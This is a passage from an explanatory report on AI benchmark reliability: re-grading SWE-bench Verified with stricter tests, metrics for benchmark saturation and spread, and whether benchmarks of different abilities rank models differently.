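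The paper reports the scores for both groups but doesn't compare their spreads or fit lines to them. The comparison below is a new calculation from those scores, using the formulas from earlier sections.

| | Top 30 agents | 29 bash-only agents |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 70.4% to 78.8% | 8.0% to 74.4% |
| Average drop (points) | 14.6 | 12.8 |
| Share of passing patches rejected | 20% | 26% |
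| rho | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Largest change in rank | 11 places | 3 places |
| Original spread (points) | 2.3 | 22.2 |
| New spread (points) | 3.2 | 16.8 |
| Spread ratio | 1.36 | 0.76 |
| Pearson's r | 0.78 | 0.996 |
| Slope b | 1.06 | 0.76 |
| Model-specific part (points) | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Both groups of agents took the same benchmark with the same added tests. The top 30 alone would suggest that the stricter tests reshuffled the leaderboard and separated the agents better, while the bash-only results suggest that the tests left the order almost unchanged and made the agents harder to separate.

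### Why rho is lower among the top 30

The main reason is range restriction, the drop in correlation that occurs when a panel contains only models of similar ability. As on AMEGA, the scores are close together, so a small change can move an agent several places in the ranking.

If the fitted line and the size of the model-specific changes were the same in both panels, we could predict the correlation in the narrow panel from the wide one:

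r_narrow = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here r is Pearson's correlation in the wide panel, and u is the narrow panel's original spread divided by the wide panel's. With r = 0.9964 and u = 0.106, the formula gives 0.78, which matches the correlation among the top 30.

The exact match is partly luck, because the slope of the line and the model-specific part of the deviations were both about 1.4 times as large among the top 30. These differences cancel out in the correlation, which depends on the size of the deviations relative to the differences that the line predicts. They don't cancel out in the spread, so the same assumptions predict a new spread of 2.3 points for the top 30, well below the actual 3.2.

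The top 30 also differ in their software, which may have added to the reshuffling. OpenHands and Prometheus v1.2, two agents that both use GPT-5, originally scored 71.8% and 71.2%. After the re-grading they scored 61.2% and 56.0%, so the gap between them grew from 0.6 points to 5.2. This is one of the more extreme pairs, and chance could have contributed to the wider gap.

The ten best bash-only agents, which share their software, kept their order much better, with a rho of 0.98, although their original spread was only 3.7 points. The range-restriction formula predicts a Pearson correlation of 0.89, and the actual value was 0.97. Ten agents are too few to be sure, but the result suggests that the narrow range does not fully explain the lower rho among the top 30.

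The original order of the top 30 was also uncertain before anyone added a test. With 500 issues, a score of about 74% has a standard error of 2.0 points, nearly as large as the panel's whole spread of 2.3 points. Comparisons between agents are more precise than this figure suggests, because every agent attempts the same issues and an easy issue helps them all. Still, another 500 issues of the same kind could have produced a noticeably different order. For the bash-only agents, an error of 2 points is small compared with their spread of 22 points.

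### Why the spread moved in opposite directions

Across the bash-only panel, the number of points an agent lost depended mostly on its original score (correlation 0.97), because an agent can only lose patches that had originally passed. The best agent lost 16.4 of its 74.4 points, and the weakest lost 2.4 of its 8.0. Individual agents lost between 21% and 34% of their passing patches, and the panel as a whole lost 26%. A uniform loss of 26% would have given a spread ratio of 0.74, compared with the actual ratio of 0.76.

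The top 30 each started with about 370 passing patches. The number they lost was almost uncorrelated with their original scores (−0.07), so the two variances add. The standard deviation was 2.3 points for the original scores and 2.0 for the losses, so the new scores should have a standard deviation of about √(2.3² + 2.0²), or 3.1 points, which is close to the actual 3.2.

Whether the spread grew or shrank depends on which agents in the bash-only panel are included. Among the ten best, the spread rose from 3.7 to 4.3 points, a ratio of 1.18, because the weaker agents in that group generally lost slightly more points than the stronger ones. Across all 29 agents, the ratio is 0.76, because the top agents had large drops compared with those near the bottom.

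The ratio in the narrow panel is more relevant to someone choosing between the best agents, but the wider spread helps only if the added differences reflect the agents' ability to fix software.

### What the drop in rho says about the original tests

Yu, Cao and colleagues interpret the low rho as a sign that the original tests assessed the agents unreliably. We can check this interpretation by asking what would have happened if the new tests had been worthless.

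Suppose they had rejected one passing patch in five at random. Gaps between the top 30 would have shrunk to about four fifths of their original size. Luck would also have caused the number of rejected patches to vary by about eight from one agent to another, or 1.5 points. The expected correlation is

0.8 × 2.3 / √((0.8 × 2.3)² + 1.5²) ≈ 0.78

which is the same as the observed Pearson correlation. Random rejection of 26% of the bash-only agents' patches would also have produced the correlation of 0.996 seen in that panel. The agreement between the old and new scores therefore can't tell us whether the rejected patches were faulty.

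The spread is slightly more informative here. If the new tests had rejected passing patches at random, the top 30 agents would have had a spread of about 2.4 points, but the actual spread was 3.2. The agents also deviated from the fitted line by 2.0 points, more than the 1.5 that chance would usually produce. So some agents' passing patches seem to fail the new tests more often than others'. These agents may write more superficial fixes, or valid fixes that happen to differ from the gold patch.

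The comparison also favoured a high rho in several ways. Nobody reran the agents, so the old and new scores contain no separate run-to-run variation. Both scores use the same 500 issues, and on 249 of them every agent's result stayed the same. No score could rise, because adding tests to a fixed set of patches cannot make a failing patch pass (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026, *Patch correctness in automated program repair*). In the top 30, four in five of the patches that originally passed still passed, so they counted towards both scores.

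If the same agents had attempted the issues a second time, their ranking would probably have changed somewhat even under the original tests. A rho of 0.82 between two gradings of the same patches leaves out this and other sources of disagreement, so it is not comparable with a rho of 0.82 between two separate runs or two different sets of issues.

The strongest evidence of weak tests comes from individual patches that fail a reasonable requirement, such as the seaborn patch that couldn't handle missing values in one input. This evidence would be just as strong if stricter grading hadn't changed the agents' ranking.

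### When the new tests were too strict

It is less certain how many of the 2,184 rejected patches were wrong. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 issues and found that 53 sets required behaviour specific to the gold patch. They revised or removed the faulty tests, and their main results use the corrected versions.

Leaving out the new tests for those 53 issues reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, across 206 issues, and raises rho to 0.86. The corrected tests account for the other 501 rejections, almost a quarter of the total. On issues where they rejected any patches, they rejected about 11 each, compared with about 8 on the other issues. The corrected tests may still be too strict, or these issues may be easier to fix incorrectly.

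The paper describes 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%. Wu and colleagues object that this is the share of issues with faulty new tests, not the share of valid patches that the tests reject. Yu, Cao and colleagues also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error, attributing 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. Because they set out to classify errors, their results are weaker evidence on wrongful rejections than a blind review of whether each patch met the requirements would have been.

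Even the paper's main example is debatable. A database tool had to pass a password to another program as text. The original test used only text passwords, so 25 patches passed even though they would fail with a numeric password. The gold patch converts the password to text first, so the new test rejects those patches. But the issue, as the paper summarises it, does not mention passwords of other types, so an engineer could reasonably see the conversion as a precaution rather than part of the task.

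An audit called PatchDiff suggests that doubtful cases are common. According to Wu and colleagues, it compared 877 passing patches on SWE-bench Verified with the gold patches and found suspicious differences in 260. Reviewers examined 77 of these and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51.

Its more conservative check ran all of the projects' own tests, including ones the benchmark normally leaves out. Only 68 of the 877 patches failed, or 7.8%, which is the figure that *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) quotes for incorrect patches that pass. This doesn't contradict the 20% from SWE-ABS, which comes from different agents and much more demanding tests. But the 20% figure depends more heavily on the gold patch being a good guide to what the issue required.

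### What developers and maintainers said in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers do the same. Its main complaint, unlike SWE-ABS's, was that the tests can reject correct solutions. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 issues that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. The tests for 35.5% of the 138 issues required particular implementation details, and those for 18.8% checked for functions that the issue didn't specify.

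One test imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the issue. A patch that solves the problem without defining a function of that name fails immediately.

OpenAI chose issues that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 issues, so at least 16% of the 500 have serious flaws. A benchmark's tests can be too strict for some issues and too lenient for others. SWE-ABS adds tests and re-grades patches that have already passed, so it can correct only the lenient tests. A correct patch that the original tests rejected still counts as a failure.

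OpenAI also found that the models it tested had seen some of the answers. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the issues, and each could reproduce parts of some issues or gold patches word for word. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 issues that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those issues were worth 6.2 points, more than the original gap between first and eighteenth place in the top 30. Contamination makes tests based on gold patches harder to trust, because a model that has memorized a gold patch is more likely to meet requirements the issue doesn't state.

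*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) looked for such demands in SWE-Milestone, another coding benchmark, which has 35 published runs. 25 of its 98 graded tasks depended on a name or file path that the description didn't give and an agent could not infer. Removing the affected tests changed some scores but left the ranking mostly unchanged, even though those tests had favoured agents that reproduced the original names.

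Software project maintainers have a higher standard for patches than passing the tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had maintainers review patches that passed SWE-bench Verified, from agents released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers would have declined to merge roughly half of the patches, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. METR does not treat this as a fixed limit on what the agents can do, because the agents had no chance to revise their patches after feedback, as a human programmer normally would. But a score of 60% does not mean that an agent resolved 60% of issues to a maintainer's satisfaction.

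Small score differences between agents may come from the computing setup rather than the agents. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the setup alone can change scores on coding benchmarks by more than the few points that often separate the leaders. SWE-ABS avoids this problem when comparing old and new scores because it grades the same patches both times, but both scores still reflect any advantage an agent's setup gave it when it produced those patches.

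Some organisations continued to use the benchmark. The research institute Epoch AI updated its testing software in March 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. It runs the agents without network access and deletes the later history of each project so that they can't look up the human fix. These precautions can't remove answers that a model learned in training.

OpenAI had suggested SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, as a replacement. Yu, Cao and colleagues had already found that its tests were no stronger than those of SWE-bench Verified. On a sample of 150 tasks, their method lowered the average score by 16.5 points, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. The problems included overly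 strict tests and tests that let incomplete fixes through.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail that includes audit results, hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, publishing item-level results with that second score would let users recalculate rho and the spread for the agents they are choosing between.

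## Benchmarks that stop separating models

A benchmark can stop being useful even if its tasks, tests and grading rules stay the same. As models improve, the best ones crowd together at the top of the scale. Checking for this means comparing this year's panel of models with last year's on the same tasks. The spread usually shows this crowding better than rho does, but it has to be read together with the scores themselves.

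### From floor to ceiling

A simple model shows how the spread usually changes. Suppose that all of a benchmark's tasks are equally difficult and that a model solves each one with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The table shows the expected scores of five models as the whole group improves. Their abilities stay half a unit apart.

| Average ability minus difficulty | Lowest to highest score | Spread (points) | Spread divided by average score |
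|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.2% to 1.8% | 0.6 | 0.74 |
| −3 | 1.8% to 11.9% | 4.1 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 26.9% to 73.1% | 18.5 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 88.1% to 98.2% | 4.1 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 98.2% to 99.8% | 0.6 | 0.01 |

The noise also shrinks near 0% and 100%, but more slowly than the gap between scores. The slope of the curve is p(1 − p), so a small gap g in ability produces a gap of about g × p(1 − p) in the scores. The standard error of a score on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing the score gap by the standard error gives g × √(n × p(1 − p)), which is five times as large at a score of 50% as at 1% or 99%. Separating the same two models equally well at 99% would therefore take about 25 times as many tasks as at 50%. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, which widens the useful range, but the spread still disappears at both ends.

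ARC-AGI-3 went through the first half of this course within a year. In this benchmark, AI agents must work out the goal and rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. When *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced it in March, people could solve all the puzzles and frontier models scored under 1%. If every model in a panel scores between 0 and 1%, the spread is at most about half a percentage point.

The gaps between models then widened quickly. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, when the previous record was 7.8% (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*). GPT-6 Astra made the next large jump in September, scoring 62.7% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026, "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb"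 and "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka"). These five scores have a standard deviation of 30 points.

Anyone who judged the benchmark by its spread in March would have discarded a good test, because it did not yet separate models. The paper introducing it called it the only unsaturated general benchmark for agents at the time, meaning that models had plenty of room to improve.

Models reach the ceiling sooner under easier conditions. With test software adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Astra was already close to a perfect score in September, according to Buntz, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November. The two models are 7.6 points apart on the standard setup but score almost the same on the adapted one. Scores on the older versions of the benchmark are also near the ceiling. "ARC-AGI-2", by Chollet and colleagues, reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, but The Algorithmic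 Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that GPT-5.6 scores above 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

Scoring rules can themselves create a floor and a ceiling. In *momom2's shortform*, the forum user momom2 objects that ARC-AGI-3 sets its 100% mark at the number of actions a typical successful person needs, heavily penalises using more and gives no credit for using fewer. Under such a rule, two agents that both beat the human baseline get the same score, however different they are. momom2 calls the result close to a yes-or-no measure of matching people. That may be a fair description of single puzzles, but it seems too strong for the total score, which has since taken many intermediate values.

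### How spread became a mark of quality

Researchers have started to grade benchmarks by how far apart they place the models. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) is an early example. A spurious correlation is a pattern that holds in most of the training data but has nothing to do with the task. For instance, a classifier that has mostly seen water birds photographed over water may learn to recognise the water. Spurious correlations benchmarks compare methods for preventing such mistakes, and score each method by its accuracy on the group of examples where it does worst.

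Bell and colleagues measured a benchmark's "discriminative power" as the standard deviation of these scores across 22 methods. It was 22.9 points on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, but only 2.2 on ImageNetBG, which tests whether classifiers rely on the backgrounds of photographs. In a footnote, they concede that a low value could also mean all the methods do equally badly on a valid test.

The best method on ImageNetBG got 78% on its worst group, which is evidence against the methods scoring alike because the benchmark was too hard for all of them. A model trained in the ordinary way was also about equally accurate on every group, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points between groups, so the methods had hardly any problem to fix. This second measurement justifies rejecting the benchmark, since the small spread between methods would not have been enough on its own.

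Two benchmarks can both have a large spread and still rank methods differently. In earlier results that Bell and colleagues reanalysed, Waterbirds and NICO++ had standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points, but the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++.

The discriminability score that Qian and colleagues use in *Benchmark²* can be written as

D = (s/x̄) × √q

where s and x̄ are the spread and the average score, as before, and q is the share of model pairs more than two points apart. They regard values above 0.4 as good and values below 0.2 as minimal. For 11 models, AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, gets 0.74. MATH-500, a set of 500 easier problems, gets 0.16.

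Most of that difference comes from dividing by the average. Calculated from the published scores with the paper's divisor n, the standard deviations are 14.8 points for AIME 2024 and 11.9 for MATH-500, but the averages are 19.4% and 71.5%. This kind of ratio is highest when every model is near zero (see the last column of the first table). D would therefore favour difficult benchmarks even if they separated the models no better than easier ones.

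The ranking of the two benchmarks reverses if we compare the spread with sampling noise. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a score of 19.4% has a standard error of 7.2 points, about half the spread. On MATH-500, a score of 71.5% has a standard error of 2.0 points, about a sixth of the spread. The two-point threshold doesn't correct for this, because one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so any two models that don't tie differ by more than the threshold.

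Qian and colleagues resampled their data 1,000 times to estimate the uncertainty in D. For AIME 2024, the average was 0.84 and the 95% interval ran from 0.54 to 1.19. They attribute this wide range to sensitivity to the particular models tested. For MATH-500, the interval ran from 0.09 to 0.52, which includes values they would rate "minimal" and values they would rate "good". The MATH-500 average was 0.27, well above the 0.16 in the main results. Resampling the same scores should not normally produce such a gap, so the two calculations may have used different sets of models.

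### A saturation index, step by step

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) look only at the top of the ranking. They call a benchmark saturated when its best models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest level that seems achievable. If the best models are indistinguishable but still score well below that level, the benchmark has stagnated.

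Their index uses the scores of the best and fifth-best models, s₁ and s₅, written as fractions. The first step is the standard error of each score:

SE(s) = √(s(1 − s)/m)

In the usual formula, m would be the number of questions n. Akhtar and colleagues use √n instead, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand and the largest would otherwise get tiny standard errors. The second step combines the two errors into the standard error of the difference:

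SE_diff = √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²)

The third step divides the gap between the two models by this error, which gives the normalised range R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE_diff. The last step turns R into an index between 0 and 1:

index = e^(−R²)

Values of 0.7 or more count as high saturation and values of 0.9 or more as very high.

On MATH-500, the top five scores in their data are 99.2, 99.0, 98.3, 98.2 and 98.2. The index uses the square root of the number of questions as the sample size, so 500 becomes 22.4. This gives standard errors of 1.9 and 2.8 points for the first and fifth scores, and 3.4 points for the difference between them. The gap of 1.0 point is 0.30 times that error, so the index is e^(−0.30²), or 0.92.

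Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, still separated the top-scoring models. The table compares the two benchmarks, first using √n, as in the paper, and then using the full number of questions.

| | MATH-500 | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between first and fifth (points) | 1.0 | 11.4 |
| Error of the difference, using √n (points) | 3.4 | 9.3 |
| Normalised range | 0.30 | 1.23 |
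| Index | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| Error of the difference, using n (points) | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Normalised range | 1.40 | 8.7 |
| Index | 0.14 | below 0.001 |

Using the full number of questions changes MATH-500's saturation from very high to low, although its top models are no easier to tell apart. If five equally good models took a test separately, chance alone would produce an average gap between the best and worst scores of about 1.6 times the standard error of the difference between two models' scores. On MATH-500, the gap is 1.40 times that error, which is smaller than the average expected from chance.

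The square root causes the opposite problem for Humanity's Last Exam. Akhtar and colleagues treat two scores as statistically similar unless they differ by more than 1.96 standard errors. The difference here is 1.23, so their test would not separate two models that are 11.4 points apart on 2,500 questions. The normalised range with the full n is easier to interpret than the index, but it is also approximate, because all the models answer the same questions and their errors are not independent.

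Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 had high or very high saturation. That count depends heavily on the index's use of the square root of n. When Akhtar and colleagues used n instead, the ranking of benchmarks by saturation stayed similar (rho = 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five. The index is therefore safer for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

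Of the benchmarks over five years old, 55% were saturated, compared with 43% of those released in the past two years, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Larger tests had lower saturation, partly because more questions mean a smaller error and therefore a larger R in the formula. Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference, although only four benchmarks had private questions.

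The index doesn't measure how far scores are from a ceiling, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench, a regularly updated set of questions, has an index of 0.99, though its top models score about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues read this as probable stagnation. Better models might gain the remaining 21 points, or some of those points might be out of reach because the questions are faulty. A ceiling can be well below 100%, as in the search collection where the leading systems already matched the original judgments about as well as other people did.

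The index also doesn't distinguish scores clustered near zero from scores clustered near the maximum. If the top five models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% on 100 tasks, the index would be 0.97. A benchmark that is still too hard for most models, as ARC-AGI-3 was in March 2026, could therefore look as saturated as MATH-500.

### One weak model and three measures of spread

Weak models can keep the standard deviation large after the leaders have converged, as in the re-judged search collection, and Bell and colleagues warn that outliers can distort it. The results that Qian and colleagues published for ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, are a clear example. Ten of the 11 models scored between 78.1% and 95.0%, while the smallest DeepSeek model scored 56.7% and accounted for 71% of the sum of squared deviations.

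One remedy is to ignore the highest and lowest scores. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the scores, which covers the middle 80% of models. The table shows how this and the other measures change when the weakest model is removed from the panel. The last row uses the ordinary standard error and assumes a test of 1,000 questions.

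| Measure on ARC | All 11 models | Without the weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation (points) | 11.3 | 5.6 |
| 10th to 90th percentile (points) | 16.1 | 11.0 |
| Gap between first and fifth (points) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Same gap divided by its standard error | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Removing one model halves the standard deviation and reduces the percentile range by a third. Neither statistic shows that the top five models are within 1.8 points of each other. The gap between first and fifth does, but its significance depends on the number of questions. With 1,000 questions, five equally able models would differ by about that much by chance, while with 15,000 the gap would be 6.6 standard errors, which is good evidence of a real difference.

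The noise-adjusted gap is the most useful of these for choosing among leading models. Someone choosing a small model to run on a phone should apply the same calculation to small models, since a benchmark that has saturated for the leading models may still separate small ones well. Subtracting the noise from the standard deviation would not have helped here, because the weak model really is much worse than the others.

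### Spread and headroom

Zhu, Wang and colleagues score a benchmark's spread separately from its headroom, the room it leaves for higher scores. They collected results on 158 benchmarks from the technical reports of 117 models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Their discrimination score combines the percentile range with the share of model pairs whose results differ by more than 2% of the observed range. Their headroom score depends mainly on how far the average result is from 100%, with more capable models weighted more heavily. A fifth of the headroom score comes from projecting the recent trend 30 days ahead.

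Across the benchmarks, the headroom and spread scores had a rank correlation of only 0.46. Zhu, Wang and colleagues give two reasons why it is low. If every model gains the same number of points, headroom shrinks but the spread doesn't change. If every model scores close to zero, there is plenty of headroom but very little spread.

Tau2-bench-Telecom, a test of customer-service agents, has one of the widest ranges in the data, with 64 points between the 10th and 90th percentiles, but its headroom is only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests many strong models near the top and a tail of much weaker ones, so the benchmark may be good at detecting weak agents but poor at ranking the best. ZeroBench, a set of visual puzzles designed to be impossible for current models, has a range of only 19 points but a headroom of 0.87, so its scores have room to spread out as models improve.

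The threshold for counting a pair of models as different has the weakness that it shrinks as scores converge, because it is a percentage of the observed range. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, gets the maximum value, with every pair counted as different. Its percentile range is 12 points, which puts the threshold at about 0.3 points. This is less than half the value of one task, so any pair that doesn't tie counts as different.

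The data also include only scores that developers chose to report, so the set of models differs from benchmark to benchmark. Only 4 models have a HumanEval score, compared with 61 for AIME 2025. Differences in spread between benchmarks therefore partly reflect which models were scored. If developers of strong models stop reporting an old benchmark, its headroom could appear to grow.

### Information left in solved tasks

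The usual response to saturation is to build a harder benchmark, which takes time and money. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tests whether the old tasks can still provide information. Two models may both solve a task, one directly and the other after trying several wrong approaches. Both get the same score, and only the transcript, the record of each model's reasoning and actions, shows the difference.

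The researchers simulated saturation with past results in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. They grouped models by half-year of release and used each group as reference models for predicting the next group's ability. A task counted as saturated if the three best reference models all solved it. For each newer model, the prediction methods received only transcripts of saturated tasks that the model had solved, and used them to estimate its ability on the remaining, harder tasks.

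The best method had a language model compare transcripts in pairs and judge which showed more ability. Its estimates for 16 newer models had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the reference models. Scoring transcripts one at a time gave an error of 1.01. Estimates based on simple features such as length had an error of 0.86, so the pairwise comparisons probably reflected more than how much a model wrote.

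However, the baseline is easy to beat because new models are usually better than those of the previous half-year. A forecast that only added the typical gain might also have done much better than 1.37. Among individual subjects, the improvement from pairwise judging was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity.

The method also failed when it would have been most useful. In early 2025, developers released the first large group of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the reasoning models' mathematical ability, with a squared error of 6.20, against 0.24 for other models released at the same time. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts reduced the error only to 3.37.

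Another practical limit is that companies often hide the reasoning in their models' transcripts. Removing the reasoning increased the error three- to fourfold in coding, cybersecurity and science. Pairwise judging without visible reasoning still beat the baseline for all six closed models tested on coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that transcripts are worth keeping after a coding benchmark saturates, but a new kind of model would still need testing on harder tasks.

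## Different abilities, similar rankings

Models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so a benchmark that now measures a different ability may still rank them in much the same order. MMLU-Pro, whose questions cover 14 subjects, is an extreme case. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, compared how models rank on each subject and found an average rho of 0.95 between subjects, and 0.99 between mathematics and physics. Someone who replaced all the economics questions with biology questions could therefore expect a rho of about 0.95, which most people would take as good evidence that the test still measured the same thing.

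### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists have been able to check for this problem since the 1950s. A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if it agrees less with tests of different abilities. If a new reasoning test ranks people the way older reasoning tests do, that is evidence of convergent validity. But if a vocabulary test also ranks them the same way, the agreement doesn't show that the new test measures reasoning.

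Rho between an original benchmark and its perturbed version checks only convergent validity. To check discriminant validity, we also need the models' scores on tests of other abilities.

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) sets a stricter standard, describing discriminant analysis as checking that reasoning scores are uncorrelated with distinct abilities such as social intelligence. Few capability benchmarks could meet it, because nearly all correlate positively with one another. Requiring only a lower correlation is more practical.

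### 56 benchmarks and 53 models

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied both ideas to 17 capability and 39 safety benchmarks. They labelled each benchmark with the concept its makers said it measured and merged similar descriptions, which gave four capability concepts (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization) and seven safety concepts, including bias, privacy and refusal of harmful requests.

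They chose 53 instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow requests) from 31 families, to cover many developers and sizes. The open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and such a wide range of models tends to raise correlations of every kind. They dropped four saturated benchmarks and four with formatting problems, then calculated rho for every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks.

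Pairs of capability benchmarks with the same label agreed no better on model rankings than pairs with different labels. With summarization excluded, the difference in average rho between the two groups of pairs was 0.00. It was −0.01 among the 27 models released before October 2024 and 0.00 among the 26 newer ones.

The labels may partly explain this. "Reasoning" here includes school arithmetic, logic puzzles from law-school entrance exams, and deciding whether two database records describe the same item. These tasks could easily require different abilities, in which case we shouldn't expect their rankings to agree especially well.

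For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues also tried to predict which individual questions each model answered correctly, first from a single ability score per model and then from a separate score for each benchmark. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that they rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Separate scores raised AUC by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. So the reasoning benchmarks differed from each other at least as much as from the knowledge benchmarks.

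Summarization did stand apart, but only two benchmarks had that label. Both compare the model's wording with a reference summary, so the scoring method may explain the difference.

Pairs of safety benchmarks with the same label had an average rho 0.29 lower than pairs of capability benchmarks with the same label, and many pairs on bias or refusal had correlations near or below zero. Desai and colleagues point out that a concept such as bias may cover several separate things, so low correlations don't necessarily mean the benchmarks are bad.

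One result suggests that the method can detect distinct traits when they exist. Models score well on refusal benchmarks by declining harmful requests, and on over-refusal benchmarks by answering harmless ones. The average rho between the two groups of benchmarks was −0.42, and scoring them separately raised AUC by 0.062. An insensitive method is therefore unlikely to explain the lack of a difference between reasoning and knowledge.

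The same comparison can identify a benchmark that measures something other than what its name suggests. BBQ, a test of social bias, has questions such as "Who is strong?" about two people who both go to the gym, where the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model can get this wrong through prejudice or careless reading. The average absolute correlation of BBQ's accuracy score was 0.15 higher with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A developer who checked a reworded BBQ only against the original would not discover this, because both versions could measure reasoning equally well.

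### Low agreement from answer formats

Desai and colleagues compared some of their rankings with HELM, an established collection of benchmark results. The two sources shared 14 benchmarks and three models. HELM's prompts include solved examples, which show a model what a valid answer looks like, while Desai and colleagues gave only instructions. Rho between the two sources averaged 0.74 on ten benchmarks and 0.25 on the other four, which require a short written answer that matches the reference exactly.

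These averages are weak evidence on their own. With three models and no ties, rho can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Desai and colleagues put the four benchmarks in a separate group because their rankings disagreed with HELM's, so their average was bound to be lower. The randomness setting also differed from HELM's, and HELM had tested the base versions of two Llama models rather than the chat versions.

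The models' outputs are better evidence that formatting was responsible. On Dyck, one of the four benchmarks, Llama-2-70B produced nothing that the program could score. The prompt for bAbI, another of the four, called for one-word replies, but 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two-word answers such as "west north", and 47 models scored zero on those questions. So answer formatting alone can produce a low rho, even if both versions test the same ability.

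A shared format can also make tests of different abilities rank models similarly. The ranking from SG-Bench's multiple-choice refusal test was closer to those from other multiple-choice benchmarks than to those from free-response refusal tests. Across all the benchmarks, sharing a language-model judge predicted a high correlation better than sharing a concept did. But nearly all the benchmarks with such a judge test refusal or over-refusal, which makes the effects of format and subject harder to separate in that comparison.

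### How many dimensions the scores have

If most benchmarks agree with each other, a few numbers per model should be enough to summarise all its scores. The usual way to check is principal component analysis. The first component is the weighted combination of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, the next captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. If p benchmarks all have the same correlation r with each other, the first component's share of the variance is

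(1 + (p − 1)r)/p

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed the scores of 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks and found an average rho of 0.79. With r = 0.79, the formula gives a share of 81%, close to the actual 79.4%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related method and reports that one factor explained 75% of the variance for 156 models on ten benchmarks.

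Researchers agree that one dimension dominates but disagree on how many there are. The table compares Zhu's count with Sha and Zhao's and with the one in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026).

| Source | Models | Benchmarks | Dimensions | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 | Keep components larger than those found in random data |
| Sha and Zhao | 4,576 | 6 | 1.7 | Weight every component by its share of the variance |
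| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 | 133 | 2 | Choose the number that best predicts hidden scores |

Part of the disagreement comes from the counting rules. Sha and Zhao's measure, effective dimensionality, is

ED = 1/Σλ²

where λ is each component's share of the variance. It equals 1 if one component explains everything and K if K components contribute equally. Applied to Zhu's 79.4%, it gives between 1.5 and 1.6, depending on how the other components divide the remainder. Zhu's "one" and Sha and Zhao's "1.7" therefore describe similar patterns. Other data can give higher counts. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) keeps three components, although the first explains almost 70% of the variance, and Zhu cites an earlier study that found eight.

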